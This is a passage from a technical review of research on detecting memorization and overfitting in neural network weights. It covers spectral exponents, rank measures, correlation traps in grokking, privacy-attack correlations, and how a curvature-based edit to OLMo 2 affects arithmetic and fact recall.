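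Later work turned α into a test for overfitting. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) treat a layer as nearly random if its α is above about 5 or 6, and as well trained if its α is between 2 and that cutoff. They consider an α of 2 ideal and anything lower a sign of possible overfitting. The argument for a boundary at exactly 2 comes from an analogy with phase transitions in physics.

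### Are the tails really power laws?

To estimate α, one chooses a starting point λ_min, takes the n eigenvalues from there upwards, and computes

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, starting the fit at 1 gives α = 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96, which would count as overfitting, while starting at 2 gives α = 1 + 3/2.08 = 2.44, which would not. Four eigenvalues are far too few for a serious fit, but even with a longer list, α stops depending on the starting point only if the tail is a power law. WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that Prakash and Martin use, chooses the starting point that gives the closest fit.

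Thamm and colleagues tested whether the weight spectra of trained image classifiers have power-law tails. They used the Hill estimator, which averages the local slope of the tail on a logarithmic plot. If the tail follows a power law, the slope is constant and the estimate should level off. In most of their networks it did not, and a separate significance test rejected a power law in six of eight cases. One layer of the large classifier VGG19 narrowly passed that test, but its estimated exponent changed from about 1 to about 2 within the tail, and a power law with a cutoff at the top fitted it better. They conclude that the exponent α is a heuristic for comparing spectra rather than a property of the tail.

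A heuristic can still be useful, and Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment doesn't depend on an exact power law. The boundary at 2 is harder to justify, because without a power law there is no reason to expect anything special there. It needs evidence that it predicts how networks behave.

### Random labels raise the rank

Two other summaries of a spectrum need no power law. The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them:

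stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2, so its stable rank is 20/16 = 1.25, although its ordinary rank is 2. Effective rank divides each singular value by their sum, to give shares pᵢ, and takes the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Both fall as the strength of the matrix concentrates in fewer directions:

| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank |
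|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

The stable rank depends heavily on the single largest value, while the effective rank gives more weight to the small ones.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a thesis that includes joint work from 2024, uses effective rank to compare networks that learned true labels with networks that had to memorize random ones. A fully connected network reached zero training error on both kinds of labels, but its middle layers ended with a much higher effective rank when the labels were random. A convolutional network (VGG) and a speech-recognition network (an LSTM) showed similar but weaker patterns. The LSTM comparison is less clean because the network never completely fitted its random labels.

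Yunis also measured whether the strongest output directions of one layer line up with the strongest input directions of the next. This alignment persisted throughout training with true labels, but appeared early and then faded with random labels.

A plausible explanation is that images in a true class share features, so a few strong directions can help classify many of them. Images grouped by a random label share no features that predict it, so the network would need more directions to fit them. This fits the experiments on filtering out wrong labels, in which deleting intermediate singular values damaged recall of shuffled labels.

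Effective rank alone can't show how much a network has memorized. Yunis found that stronger weight decay also lowers it in image, speech and language models. A network with a high effective rank may have memorized a lot, or may have been trained with little weight decay. The random-label result is informative because the two networks being compared differ only in their labels, but someone inspecting a finished model has no matching network to compare it with.

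### Outliers that survive shuffling

Counting correlation traps is an attempt to detect overfitting without a comparison network. The procedure randomly shuffles the entries of a trained weight matrix, computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to them. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that lies above the law's upper edge by more than random fluctuation would explain.

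Shuffling destroys every relationship between weights but keeps their values. So a trap must come from the values, not from how the weights are arranged, despite its name. One very large weight is enough, and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) gives a short proof. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the length of its longest column, which is at least the size of its largest entry. If the typical size of the weights is σ, a single weight larger than σ(√N + √M) in an N by M matrix therefore puts a singular value beyond the random edge, wherever the shuffle moves that weight. For a layer with 784 inputs and 200 outputs, the threshold is about 42σ.

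They also describe traps as shifts in the average weight, which shuffling preserves too. Even a small shift can be enough. In a random 200 by 200 matrix, adding slightly more than 0.07σ to every entry pushes one eigenvalue out of the bulk. A trap therefore indicates an unusual weight distribution, which may have causes other than overfitting.

### Collapse late in training

The main evidence for traps comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Prakash and Martin kept training after that point. In their first experiment, a three-layer network learned handwritten digits from 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times the usual size. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this last phase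 anti-grokking.

A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 did the same. Its average test accuracy was 40% before it generalized, 97% while it generalized, and 68% afterwards. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes both declines as a return to chance. This overstates them, because guessing would get 10% of the digits and less than 1% of the sums right.

The table gives the number of traps in each phase, with the sums averaged over eight weight matrices.

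| Network and layer | Before generalizing | Around peak accuracy | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digits with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

With weight decay, the digit classifier developed fewer traps and its accuracy fell only slightly before levelling off. This supports a link between traps and the decline in accuracy, although weight decay could reduce both independently by keeping individual weights small. The 7.5 figure also has a standard deviation of 5.6, so its difference from 2 is uncertain.

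The 2025 paper's table lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy in the run without weight decay, but the 2026 papers list none. The 2025 paper's text and separate statistical test also indicate none, so the table entry may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters because a trap at peak accuracy would mean that traps can appear before any harm occurs.

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) also test an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. It learned invented facts, such as how A relates to B and B to C, and had to combine them to infer how A relates to C. Traps appeared around when its test loss stopped falling and started to rise. When they changed the overall scale of the digit classifier's weights, traps still appeared only in the last phase, so the number of traps does not just follow the total size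 of the weights.

The exponent α worked less well. In the digit classifier, its average over two layers fell from 4.0 to 2.9 at peak accuracy and then to 1.1. The theory predicts this decline, but the ideal value at the peak is 2. In modular addition, α was near 2 at the peak and then rose. Prakash and Martin attribute the rise to forgetting and say that this network's layers were overfitted in every phase, which distorts the fit. If α can either rise or fall when test accuracy declines, α below 2 isn't a general sign of overfitting.

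### Traps do not count memories

A network that has fitted its training data but can't yet generalize is relying on memorization, yet it has no traps. Feldman's memorization score, averaged over a training set, is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, because a test example stands in for a training example that the network never saw. For the modular-addition network, this gives about 0.60 before generalization, 0.03 around the peak and 0.32 after the decline. The network has nearly five traps per matrix after the decline but none before generalization, when its score is about twice as high.

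Prakash and Martin accept this. They use the early phase as a control and do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces traps. The traps seem to indicate the loss of a general rule that the network had already learned.

In the digit classifier, the strongest input direction of the first layer looked like noise at first, like a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and like a digit, perhaps an 8, after accuracy declined. One weight in that layer had reached about −14.8, while none had started larger than about 0.29. The network had also begun to react to the overall brightness of an image. When the pixels of each test image were scrambled, most of its answers fell into a few classes, especially "5". Given random noise with similar statistics, it answered "5" almost every time. Replacing one trap direction with a random vector weakened this bias.

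The papers interpret the digit shapes as memorized training examples. But they don't match the shapes to particular training images, so the shapes could equally be blurred averages of a class.

Replacing a single trap usually either lowered both test and training accuracy further or changed them very little. Prakash and Martin propose sorting traps by how much replacing them changes the network's output on random inputs, which requires no real data. Within one network, this score closely followed the change in test performance. But they label a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so the label includes traps whose replacement makes the network less accurate.

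They also found many traps, and many layers with α below 2, in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They offer this as a reason for further testing, not as proof of harm. Neither model comes with a trap-free earlier version for comparison.

### Identifying training members

Another way to validate a spectral measure is to compare it with the success of a privacy attack on the network. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and it succeeds to the extent that the network responds differently to training records than to new ones. The strongest attacks take a lot of compute, so Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, asked whether the weights alone could predict how well those attacks would work.

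The experiments used 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 44 trained on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records in ten classes. Each network had one to eight hidden layers of 512 to 4,096 neurons and was trained at one of two learning rates, with or without weight decay. The attack, LiRA, trains 64 more networks, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target network resembles more on that record.

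Preen and Smith measured the attack's success in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a training record scores higher than a new one. The strict measure is the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 new records. The table shows the rank correlation between each network property and these measures across the 44 networks.

| Property of the network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Volkert | Strict measure, CIFAR-10 | Strict measure, Volkert |
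|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank predicts overall success better than the accuracy gap, the usual easy-to-compute warning sign, and the two together predict it better than either alone. Networks that spread their strength over more directions also leak more, which agrees with the random-label experiments. The exponent α has almost no relation to AUROC on CIFAR-10 and a moderate one on Volkert.

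However, stable rank also correlates with test accuracy (0.73 and 0.57), so the more accurate networks also leak more. With accuracy held fixed, the published figures still imply a partial correlation between stable rank and AUROC of about 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on Volkert.

Network size is a more serious rival explanation. Before training, a random 512 by 512 matrix has a stable rank of about 128, and a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has one of about 1,024. Preen and Smith write that stable rank seems to act mainly as a proxy for capacity in their experiment. Larger networks can memorize more, so the correlation may reflect little more than capacity. Comparing networks of identical size, or dividing each stable rank by its value at the start of training, would help separate the effect of size from that of memorization.

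The strict measure counts only the records that the attack can identify with confidence, so it comes closer to measuring whether a network has memorized particular records. Stable rank fails to predict attack success by this measure, with no relation on CIFAR-10 and a negative one on Volkert. A related quantity that combines α with the size of the largest eigenvalues does better, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.41, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

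Even if stable rank correlated perfectly with how much a network has memorized, it would describe only the network as a whole. Two networks with the same stable rank could have memorized entirely different records, and stable rank doesn't show which directions to delete. The curvature edit ranks individual directions, so its ranking can be tested by deleting them.

### Large outliers and flat directions

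The work on traps associates overfitting with a few unusually large eigenvalues, whereas the curvature experiments find memorized content in directions that barely affect the average loss. Both can be true in principle, because a direction with a large singular value could still have little effect on the average loss if only a few inputs activate it. In the last layer of OLMo 2, the directions with the largest singular values responded more to memorized text.

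The traps in the digit classifier probably aren't of this kind. The one that Prakash and Martin replaced pushed many test images towards the same answer. They trained the network with squared error, so confident predictions don't flatten the loss. A direction that changes the output on many inputs should then be sharp on average, and an edit that deletes flat directions would leave it in place.

If so, the two lines of work describe different failures. In one, the network stores individual answers, each of which matters to few examples. This can happen without outliers in the spectrum, and the higher effective rank of networks trained on random labels suggests that the stored answers spread over many directions of moderate strength. In the other, the network applies a distorted rule to nearly everything. Both are called "overfitting" because both leave training accuracy high and test accuracy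 low.

Removing flat directions and removing traps also had different results. In the small transformer that memorized regression tasks, deleting flat directions from one MLP restored about half of the general ability the transformer had lost. Replacing traps one at a time mostly failed to restore the digit classifier's accuracy, perhaps because the old rule no longer existed in the weights, or because several traps have to be replaced at once.

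None of these studies measured the curvature along a trap. The digit classifier is small enough to calculate it exactly, and its saved checkpoints cover a memorizing phase without traps and a declining phase with traps. Running the curvature edit on checkpoints from both phases would show whether flat directions hold the early memories and whether the traps remain after the edit.

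## Why does arithmetic break when reasoning survives?

The curvature edit damages arithmetic much more than logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7B OLMo 2 model on standard benchmarks and compared it with the original model and the BalancedSubnet version. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions. The other tasks in the table come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks for language models.

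| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Navigation (do these steps lead back to the start?) | 70.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
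| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth?) | 82.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| MMLU-Pro computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |

Multistep arithmetic and object counting account for about 60% of the curvature edit's net drop in score on BIG-Bench Hard. On the other 25 tasks, the edit lowers the average score by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.2 for BalancedSubnet.

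Each BIG-Bench Hard task in the table has 250 questions, so the edited model gets 44 fewer arithmetic problems and 57 fewer counting problems right, far more than chance would explain. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions and could be chance, and the gain in computer science is a single question.

Some of the reasoning scores could hardly have fallen, because the original model was already doing about as well as guessing. On three tasks that involve tracking objects as people swap them, it scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% with three, five and seven options. Boolean expressions, web of lies and logical deduction are better evidence that reasoning survives, because the original model did much better than guessing on them.

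### Other possible causes

Answer format does not seem to fully explain why scores fall more on arithmetic than on logic. Arithmetic and counting problems require an exact number, while most of the logic tasks offer a few options, so a small disturbance could lower scores more on the number tasks. However, the model's margin over guessing also falls by more than half on MMLU-Pro mathematics, which offers up to ten options, and the score on word sorting, which requires an exact written answer, stays at 13.6%.

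General damage to the model doesn't explain the pattern well either. BalancedSubnet raises perplexity more than the curvature edit does, yet it lowers the multistep arithmetic score by only 2 points, compared with 17.6 for the curvature edit. Object counting, however, falls sharply under both edits and may simply be fragile. Merullo and colleagues do not report results on these tasks for the SVD edit, so it's unclear whether an edit that ignores curvature would hurt arithmetic as much.

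The other MMLU-Pro subjects mostly fit the pattern. After mathematics, the largest losses are in business (5.7 points), health (4.4), chemistry (4.2) and physics (3.7), while psychology gains a point. Business, chemistry and physics questions often involve calculation, but health questions rarely do, so lost facts may explain the drop in health. The engineering score falls by less than a point, but the original model scored only 15.4% there.

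### One wrong sum

Merullo and colleagues print a GSM8K problem in which Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. Both the original and edited models correctly work out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both write the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then correctly answers 260, but the edited model answers 220. The two models' solutions don't always match this closely, but Goodfire attributes most of the drop in maths scores to arithmetic errors like this one.

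GSM8K is scored only on the final answer, so one mistake loses the whole problem. The edited model keeps 66% of its original GSM8K score. If a typical problem has three operations and nothing else goes wrong, each operation needs to survive the edit only 87% of the time, since 0.87³ is about 0.66. The model keeps 40% of its score on multistep arithmetic, where expressions usually have seven operations. That gives a similar survival rate of 88% per operation.

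Accuracy seems to fall more on standalone sums than on sums within word problems. Merullo and colleagues generated a set of two-digit additions and subtractions, called SimpleMath, and report that their maths benchmarks keep 66% to 74% of their original scores. GSM8K and MMLU-Pro mathematics are at the lower end, so the 74% is probably SimpleMath. If every operation in a three-step problem survived at that rate, GSM8K would keep only about 41% of its score, but it keeps at least 66%. The sums in GSM8K solutions may be easier, though, with smaller or rounder numbers.

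The printed example of improved Boolean reasoning is less convincing. The expression is "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "or" before "and", and both wrongly work out "False or not (True)" as true. The original then miscopies the "and" as "or" and answers true. The edited model copies it correctly and reaches the right answer, false, despite the same two logical errors.

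### Arithmetic prompts and flat directions

Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly prompts from four tasks activate the sharpest tenth and the flattest half of the directions in the edited layers. Relative to clean text, SimpleMath prompts activated the flat directions more strongly than the sharp ones, as memorized text does. Boolean expression prompts had activations closer to those of clean text. The edit did more damage to the tasks that relied more on flat directions, although four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

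The flat directions might respond to digits and symbols rather than to calculation. SimpleMath prompts are mostly digits and symbols, and some of the memorized passages are runs of numbers. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked five language models either to calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 or to spell it out in words, and traced which connections inside the model each task used. Calculating used similar connections whether the expression was in digits or in words, but spelling it out used different ones. Using the spelling-out task as a control for OLMo 2 could settle the question. If it activates the flat directions as strongly as sums do, their activation on sums is little evidence that they are involved in calculation.

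Kisako and colleagues also found that the connections for arithmetic were largely separate from those for grammar and word meaning. An edit could therefore damage arithmetic while leaving the model's language intact. They did not test logical reasoning.

### Three explanations

The drop in accuracy shows that arithmetic depends on the directions the edit removed. It does not show that the original model was reciting answers, because a mechanism that calculates every sum afresh would also fail if it used those directions. Merullo and colleagues leave the cause open. The main candidates make different predictions about errors:

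| Explanation | Sums most likely to fail after the edit | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorized individual sums | Sums that are rare in the training data, whatever their size | Answers to other, more familiar sums |
| The model combines many narrow rules | Groups of sums that share a pattern, such as a range or a last digit | Answers that still fit the surviving rules |
| The model uses a precise numerical mechanism | Sums of all kinds, especially those with large numbers | Near misses, such as answers off by 1 or 10 |

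The prediction about rare sums comes from the averaging argument, by which frequent items should be harder to remove.

### Stored sums and narrow rules

Goodfire compares the model's arithmetic to how people rely on memorized multiplication tables. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for something like this inside four language models, including Llama 3 8B. They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation on a different sum and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get most sums right.

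They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every answer in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule leaves 31 possible answers. A rule for results ending in 8 would narrow them to 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could pick out 158.

When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Although Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules themselves as memorized, they conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor look up memorized sums.

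The sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching rule neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. An edit could therefore break many sums by slightly weakening this support, without deleting any rule completely.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that the models used for all three formats. This is evidence against the models recalling memorized strings such as "226 − 68 = 158", since we wouldn't expect an equation memorized as text to involve the same neurons as a word problem. The result doesn't rule out an internal table of sums used for every format.

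Naganna and colleagues also took arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. However, the successful run used the same numbers, so the copied activations may have already contained the answer.

### Numbers on circles

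A precise numerical mechanism is the main alternative to narrow rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models and found that each represents a number a as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle with period T represents the remainder when a number is divided by T. In the example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the number 17 is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, position 2 on period 5, position 7 on period 10 and position 17 on period 100. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle.

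The circles differ in how well they separate numbers. Neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2 but only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, so a small disturbance there could turn 17 into 16 or 18. Numbers that differ by 10 share a position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle of period 100 and the straight line separate them.

The errors of GPT-J, one of the three models, are consistent with this. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for failures to carry digits but found no sign of them. They suspect that the errors arise when later layers convert the result into an answer.

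The edited OLMo 2's answer of 220 instead of 260 is only weak evidence for the same mechanism. The two numbers share a position on the three smaller circles, but almost any plausible wrong answer would share it too, because every number in the sheep problem ends in 0. The answer is also not a near miss, because 220 and 260 are far apart on the circle of period 100.

Merullo and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that flat directions could contain delicate structure for arithmetic. But Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles make addition more robust, because each circle can correct errors in the others. They tested addition on a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number representations. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right result for fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A mechanism with this redundancy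 should tolerate small disturbances, though it could still fail if an edit removed a whole circle.

### A general mechanism in 28 neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a mechanism used for many tasks can occupy a very small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they identified 28 neurons that add numbers, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18's MLP. Silencing them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

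The model uses the same neurons to work out months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the internal result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, which often made the model answer with the corresponding number.

The neurons form groups, each handling a circle with a different period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing only those two on month questions moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it, which is the kind of small error we would expect from damage to a precise mechanism.

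Flat directions could hold a mechanism like this if few tokens in the curvature sample require a sum. The edit could then easily damage arithmetic even if arithmetic is a general skill.

The rule-based account and the circle-based account also overlap. A neuron that responds when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by 5 follows a narrow rule but can also be part of the circle of period 5. The two accounts differ mainly on whether such neurons work together systematically. A model may use both methods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circle-based account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J.

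None of these studies examined OLMo 2. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations in many language models, but how cleanly they separate numbers depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. OLMo 2 may therefore add numbers somewhat differently from the models in these studies.

### Calculating the sum or writing it down

The position of the edited layers suggests that the edit may leave the calculation intact. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers like OLMo 2 7B, has combined the two numbers by layer 18. The edit to OLMo 2 starts at layer 23, so for the same prompt, the earlier layers produce the same activations as in the original model. If OLMo 2 calculates at a similar depth, the edited model still computes the right sum but fails to turn it into the right token.

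Feucht and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an unedited model, Llama 3.1 8B. They took some month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied its internal result into an addition prompt. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, so it had calculated correctly but failed to convert the number to a month.

Researchers could check this in OLMo 2 by training a linear classifier to read the answer from the activations at layer 22. If the classifier predicts the correct sum on problems the edited model gets wrong, the edit has damaged the later steps. This test would locate the damage but wouldn't show whether the model had calculated the sum or retrieved a memorized answer.

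Researchers could tell those possibilities apart by counting how often each sum appears in OLMo 2's public training data and checking whether rarer sums fail more often after the edit. Small numbers are both common and easy, so the comparison should use sums of similar size. Reversed pairs such as 37 + 48 and 48 + 37 would be especially useful, because they have the same answer but may occur at different rates. The edit could break one and spare the other if the model memorized them as separate items, but it should affect both almost equally if the model adds angles on circles.

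The wrong answers to SimpleMath problems would help test whether arithmetic fails because a numerical mechanism is damaged or because memories are lost. Merullo and colleagues report accuracy but not how far the wrong answers were from the right ones. Many answers off by 1 or 10 would favour a damaged mechanism, provided that the original model's errors were not already of that kind. Deleting random directions, the control missing from the recitation tests, would show whether arithmetic depends especially on flat directions.

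## Why does closed-book fact recall suffer while open-book answering holds?

The curvature edit makes OLMo 2 noticeably worse at recalling facts, but does much less damage when the prompt contains the answer. Merullo and colleagues tested the 7B model on both kinds of question. The open-book version of TriviaQA adds the relevant Wikipedia page to each trivia question. PopQA and Relations contain questions about single facts, such as the capital of a country. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice questions about elementary science, which can be given with or without the fact needed to answer them.

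| Test | Where the answer is | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Weights | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA | Weights | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Relations | Weights | 74.9% | 64.4% | – |
| OpenBookQA | Weights | 80.4% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TriviaQA with its source page | Prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| OpenBookQA with the fact | Prompt | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |

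TriviaQA gives the clearest comparison, with the edit lowering the score by 13.2 points without the source page and by 4.0 with it. The original model does slightly worse with the page, while the edited model does 7.2 points better, so the edited model must be using the page to answer some questions it can no longer answer from memory. BalancedSubnet shows the opposite pattern, lowering the score by 1.4 points without the page and by 5.2 with it, so general damage doesn't explain the edit's effect.

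OpenBookQA is weaker evidence because its score hardly changes even without the supplied fact, so the stable score with the fact doesn't show that supplying it prevents a drop. Elementary science may be too common in the training data for the edit to remove, or the answer options may help, since a model can sometimes pick an answer from a list when it can't produce it unaided. The history questions in MMLU-Pro also depend on facts and offer up to ten options, and the edit lowers the score on them only from 34.7% to 33.1%.

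The activations in the edited layers are consistent with the scores. Relative to clean text, TriviaQA and arithmetic prompts both activate the flat directions more strongly than the sharp ones. Memorized passages activate the flat half about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA prompts that include the fact.

### Common and rare facts

The Relations test covers 26 kinds of fact, and the edit affects them unevenly. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changes by a few points in either direction, while accuracy on company CEOs falls by 78% of its original value. If the averaging argument is right, rare facts should suffer most.

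Merullo and colleagues did not count how often each fact appears in OLMo 2's training data. They took the order of the relations from results for OLMo 1, an earlier model with different training data. Even for OLMo 1, the order reflects how readily the model learns a linear representation of each relation, which only roughly follows frequency.

The relations also differ in how easily the answer can be guessed and how often it changes. A country's largest city is often its capital, so a model can guess the capital from related knowledge, but little about a company suggests who runs it. CEOs also change, so the training data contain conflicting answers. PopQA would allow a better test because it records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. Comparing popular and obscure subjects within one relation would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the type of fact.

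### How many facts fit in a matrix?

A simple mathematical model shows why stored facts might be fragile. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) represents each fact as a pair of random vectors with d entries, an input e (say, a city) and an output u (its country). A single d by d matrix W must store p such pairs. For input eᵢ, each possible output uⱼ gets the score uⱼᵀWeᵢ, and W has stored the fact if the correct output uᵢ scores highest.

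The simplest way to store the facts is the Hebbian rule, which adds one rank-one part for each:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_pe_pᵀ

When p is much larger than d, the inputs can't all be perpendicular, so each fact adds noise to the others' scores. The load on the matrix is α = p log p / d². If scores are scaled so that wrong ones have a standard deviation of 1, correct ones under the Hebbian rule average √(log p / α) and also have a standard deviation of 1.

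The highest of p random wrong scores is about √(2 log p), and the lowest of the p correct scores is about √(2 log p) below their average. For every fact to be recalled, that average must therefore be at least 2√(2 log p), which limits α to 1/8.

The best possible matrix reaches α = 1/2. It removes most of the variation among correct scores and places nearly all of them just above √(2 log p), so their average can be half as large. For d = 4,096, these limits correspond to about 174,000 facts with the Hebbian rule and 628,000 with the best matrix. The limits are exact only for very large matrices. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the higher limit for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs, and Barnfield and colleagues (2026) proved that it also holds when all inputs share the same outputs.

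A matrix this full has almost no margin for error. Deleting a random tenth of its parts lowers the correct scores by about 10% but narrows the spread of the wrong scores by only about 5%. In a very large matrix filled to capacity, that would lose most of the facts. Real models may be well below capacity, and their facts are not random pairs, so this doesn't predict how many facts the curvature edit should remove.

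Ranking directions by singular value or by curvature also has limits in this model. At capacity, the singular values of the best matrix have the same quarter-circle distribution as those of a random square matrix, so a matrix full of facts can look untrained. If all the facts are equally common, K-FAC gives every direction about the same curvature. Distinctly low-curvature directions appear only if some inputs are much more common than others, and the rare facts can then end up in those directions.

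Open-book answering can use one mechanism to find and copy the answer to every question, rather than a separate entry for each fact. Many examples use this mechanism, so the loss should curve sharply along its weight directions. But copying also relies on attention, so open-book answers might hold up only because the curvature edit doesn't change attention.

### Pruning damages recall before reading

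Pruning experiments help separate these explanations because they remove weights from both attention and MLP blocks. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They used SparseGPT, which removes weights from each layer while keeping the layer's outputs on a small text sample as close as possible to the originals. The table shows how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

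| Task | Where the answer is | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with evidence | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| Questions with a made-up answer in the prompt | Prompt only | 70% |
| Learning a linear classifier from examples | Prompt only | 60% |

Recall therefore fails before reading does, even when pruning also removes attention weights. The 70% figure may exaggerate how robust reading is, because pruning also weakens the model's memory of the true fact, which competes with the made-up answer. The classifier task avoids this problem, since no stored fact competes with the examples. Jin and colleagues found the same difference between separately trained larger and smaller models, as expected if the number of weights limits how many facts a model can store.

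*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a newer comparison of compression methods, seems to find the reverse. It reports that compressed models keep most of their knowledge but lose much of their reasoning. Removing half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, a pruning method, left 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Its score on the GSM8K math benchmark fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

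Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure knowledge. von Rad and colleagues use multiple-choice tests and don't correct the scores for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options, fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original margin over guessing. On GSM8K, one mistake can ruin a long solution. The comparison shows that choosing an answer survives pruning better than working through a problem, but it doesn't test whether free recall survives better than reading.

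The text used to guide pruning also affects how much accuracy a model loses. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length lose a lot of accuracy when that text contains only prompts. Adding the model's own reasoning prevents much of the loss. An ability can therefore look fragile because the text contains too few examples of it.

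### When deleting small parts improves recall

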